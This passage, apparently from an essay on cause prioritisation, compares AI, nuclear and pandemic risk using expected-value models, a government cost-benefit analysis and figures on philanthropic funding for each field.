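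Their estimates also include the danger of waiting. One researcher put the chance of avoiding catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics over the next century or so at 97 percent in the 2027 case and 95 percent in the 2045 case. The other put it at 98.5 and 95.5 percent. By these estimates, the extra years of exposure lower the chance by two or three percentage points, which one researcher said had little effect on the overall result. But they counted only catastrophes that would cause extinction or spoil the long-term future, which excludes wars that many people would want to prevent.

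The figures are guesses, and the researchers say that repeating the exercise on another day could change the ranking. Their career advice is easier to apply. An experienced official who can act now has the most influence if AI comes soon, while a student who will reach a senior post in 2040 can do more if it comes late. The same should hold for nuclear and pandemic policy, so a student entering those fields is implicitly assuming a long lag.

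### High risk can make prevention less valuable

People who think AI work outweighs everything else often appeal to the enormous number of people who could live in the future if humanity avoids extinction. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses a series of models to argue that high estimates of extinction risk weaken this case.

In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the same value v, and each brings the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of all these centuries is v(1 − r)/r. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it. The gain is

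f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out, so halving the risk from 20 to 10 percent is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2 to 1 percent. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also shortens the future they would save, because the danger returns every century. Cutting the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century during a dangerous period and 0.1 percent a century afterward. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries of human life if the period lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and 0.4 if it lasts twenty.

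The case for prevention weakens a lot only if AI never makes the world safe or takes many centuries to do so. A 30-year adoption lag therefore barely weakens it. Thorstad sets aside the claim that AI will end the dangerous period, because it raises too many other questions for one paper. His argument applies to AI risk as much as to nuclear risk, so it reduces the priority of AI risk over nuclear risk wherever that priority rests on the distant future. For people alive today, the ordinary intuition that reducing a larger risk does more good is correct, because halving a 20 percent risk saves ten times as many of them as halving a 2 percent risk.

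### What a government should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for prevention without relying on any view about future generations. They apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety. If people will pay an average of $700 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 people will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

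Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They list measures that the United States could take over a decade, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that monitors water for new pathogens, diplomacy to reduce nuclear danger, and AI safety research. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

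1. A catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

About 80 percent of that goes to Americans alive now. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

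Their calculation doesn't account for the chance that AI removes the dangers first, but this is easy to add. On the cautious estimate, the measures still pay for themselves unless the chance that AI makes them redundant by the end of the decade is more than about 38 percent. On the 0.5-point estimate, that chance would have to be almost 90 percent. Either forecast would be hard to justify, given how slowly the relevant institutions change.

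The weakest part of Shulman and Thornley's argument is their estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking readers to imagine 1,000 versions of today's world and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. More than half of the total risk they start from comes from AI. Without AI, their figures imply about a 0.8 percent chance of catastrophe per decade from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the measures would have to remove about an eighth of that risk.

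The pandemic measures, which account for most of the cost, have firmer support. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that figure, lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost. Preventing one such pandemic in five would achieve that reduction if the yearly chance is 1 percent, and one in ten would be enough at the 2 to 3 percent that Madhav and colleagues estimated.

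### Where the money is going

Philanthropy for AI safety has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Its staff expect to direct around $1 billion to AI in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funder, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The two figures may not cover exactly the same work.

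Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues is tiny by comparison and fell sharply before the recent AI boom. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, quotes figures from a database of peace and security grants showing a drop from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021. The source is secondhand, but a decline is plausible. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, which estimated that it provided about 45 percent of the field's philanthropic money, announced that it would leave. The foundation's stated reason was unrelated to AI. Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the MacArthur board no longer saw a way to reach its goal of eliminating stockpiles of weapons-usable material.

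Carnegie Corporation, which calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security, has since brought together several funders. Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks* puts the group's budget at $10.2 million over two years. In January 2026 the group awarded $5.44 million to 12 of nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports more than $68 million in promising proposals, and the January grants would pay for about 8 percent of them. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) announced the foundation's own awards on the same day. Allowing for overlap, the two rounds come to about $10.7 million, roughly 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving's staff expect to direct to AI this year. The group opened a second call for proposals in April, according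 to Global Challenges Foundation's *Call for proposals to reduce nuclear risks* (2026).

Pandemic work receives more public money. The Pandemic Fund (2026), an international fund that helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million to 20 projects in February. Coefficient Giving is expanding its biosecurity grants along with its AI grants. But its *2025 Letter from the CEO* notes that governments are cutting development aid, which pays for some of the clinics and laboratories that would detect an outbreak.

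The International Energy Agency expected the world to invest about $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, nearly all of it from companies, households and governments. Moving a few hundred million dollars from climate philanthropy to AI would hardly change that total. Nuclear policy, by contrast, lost almost half its philanthropic money when a single foundation left.
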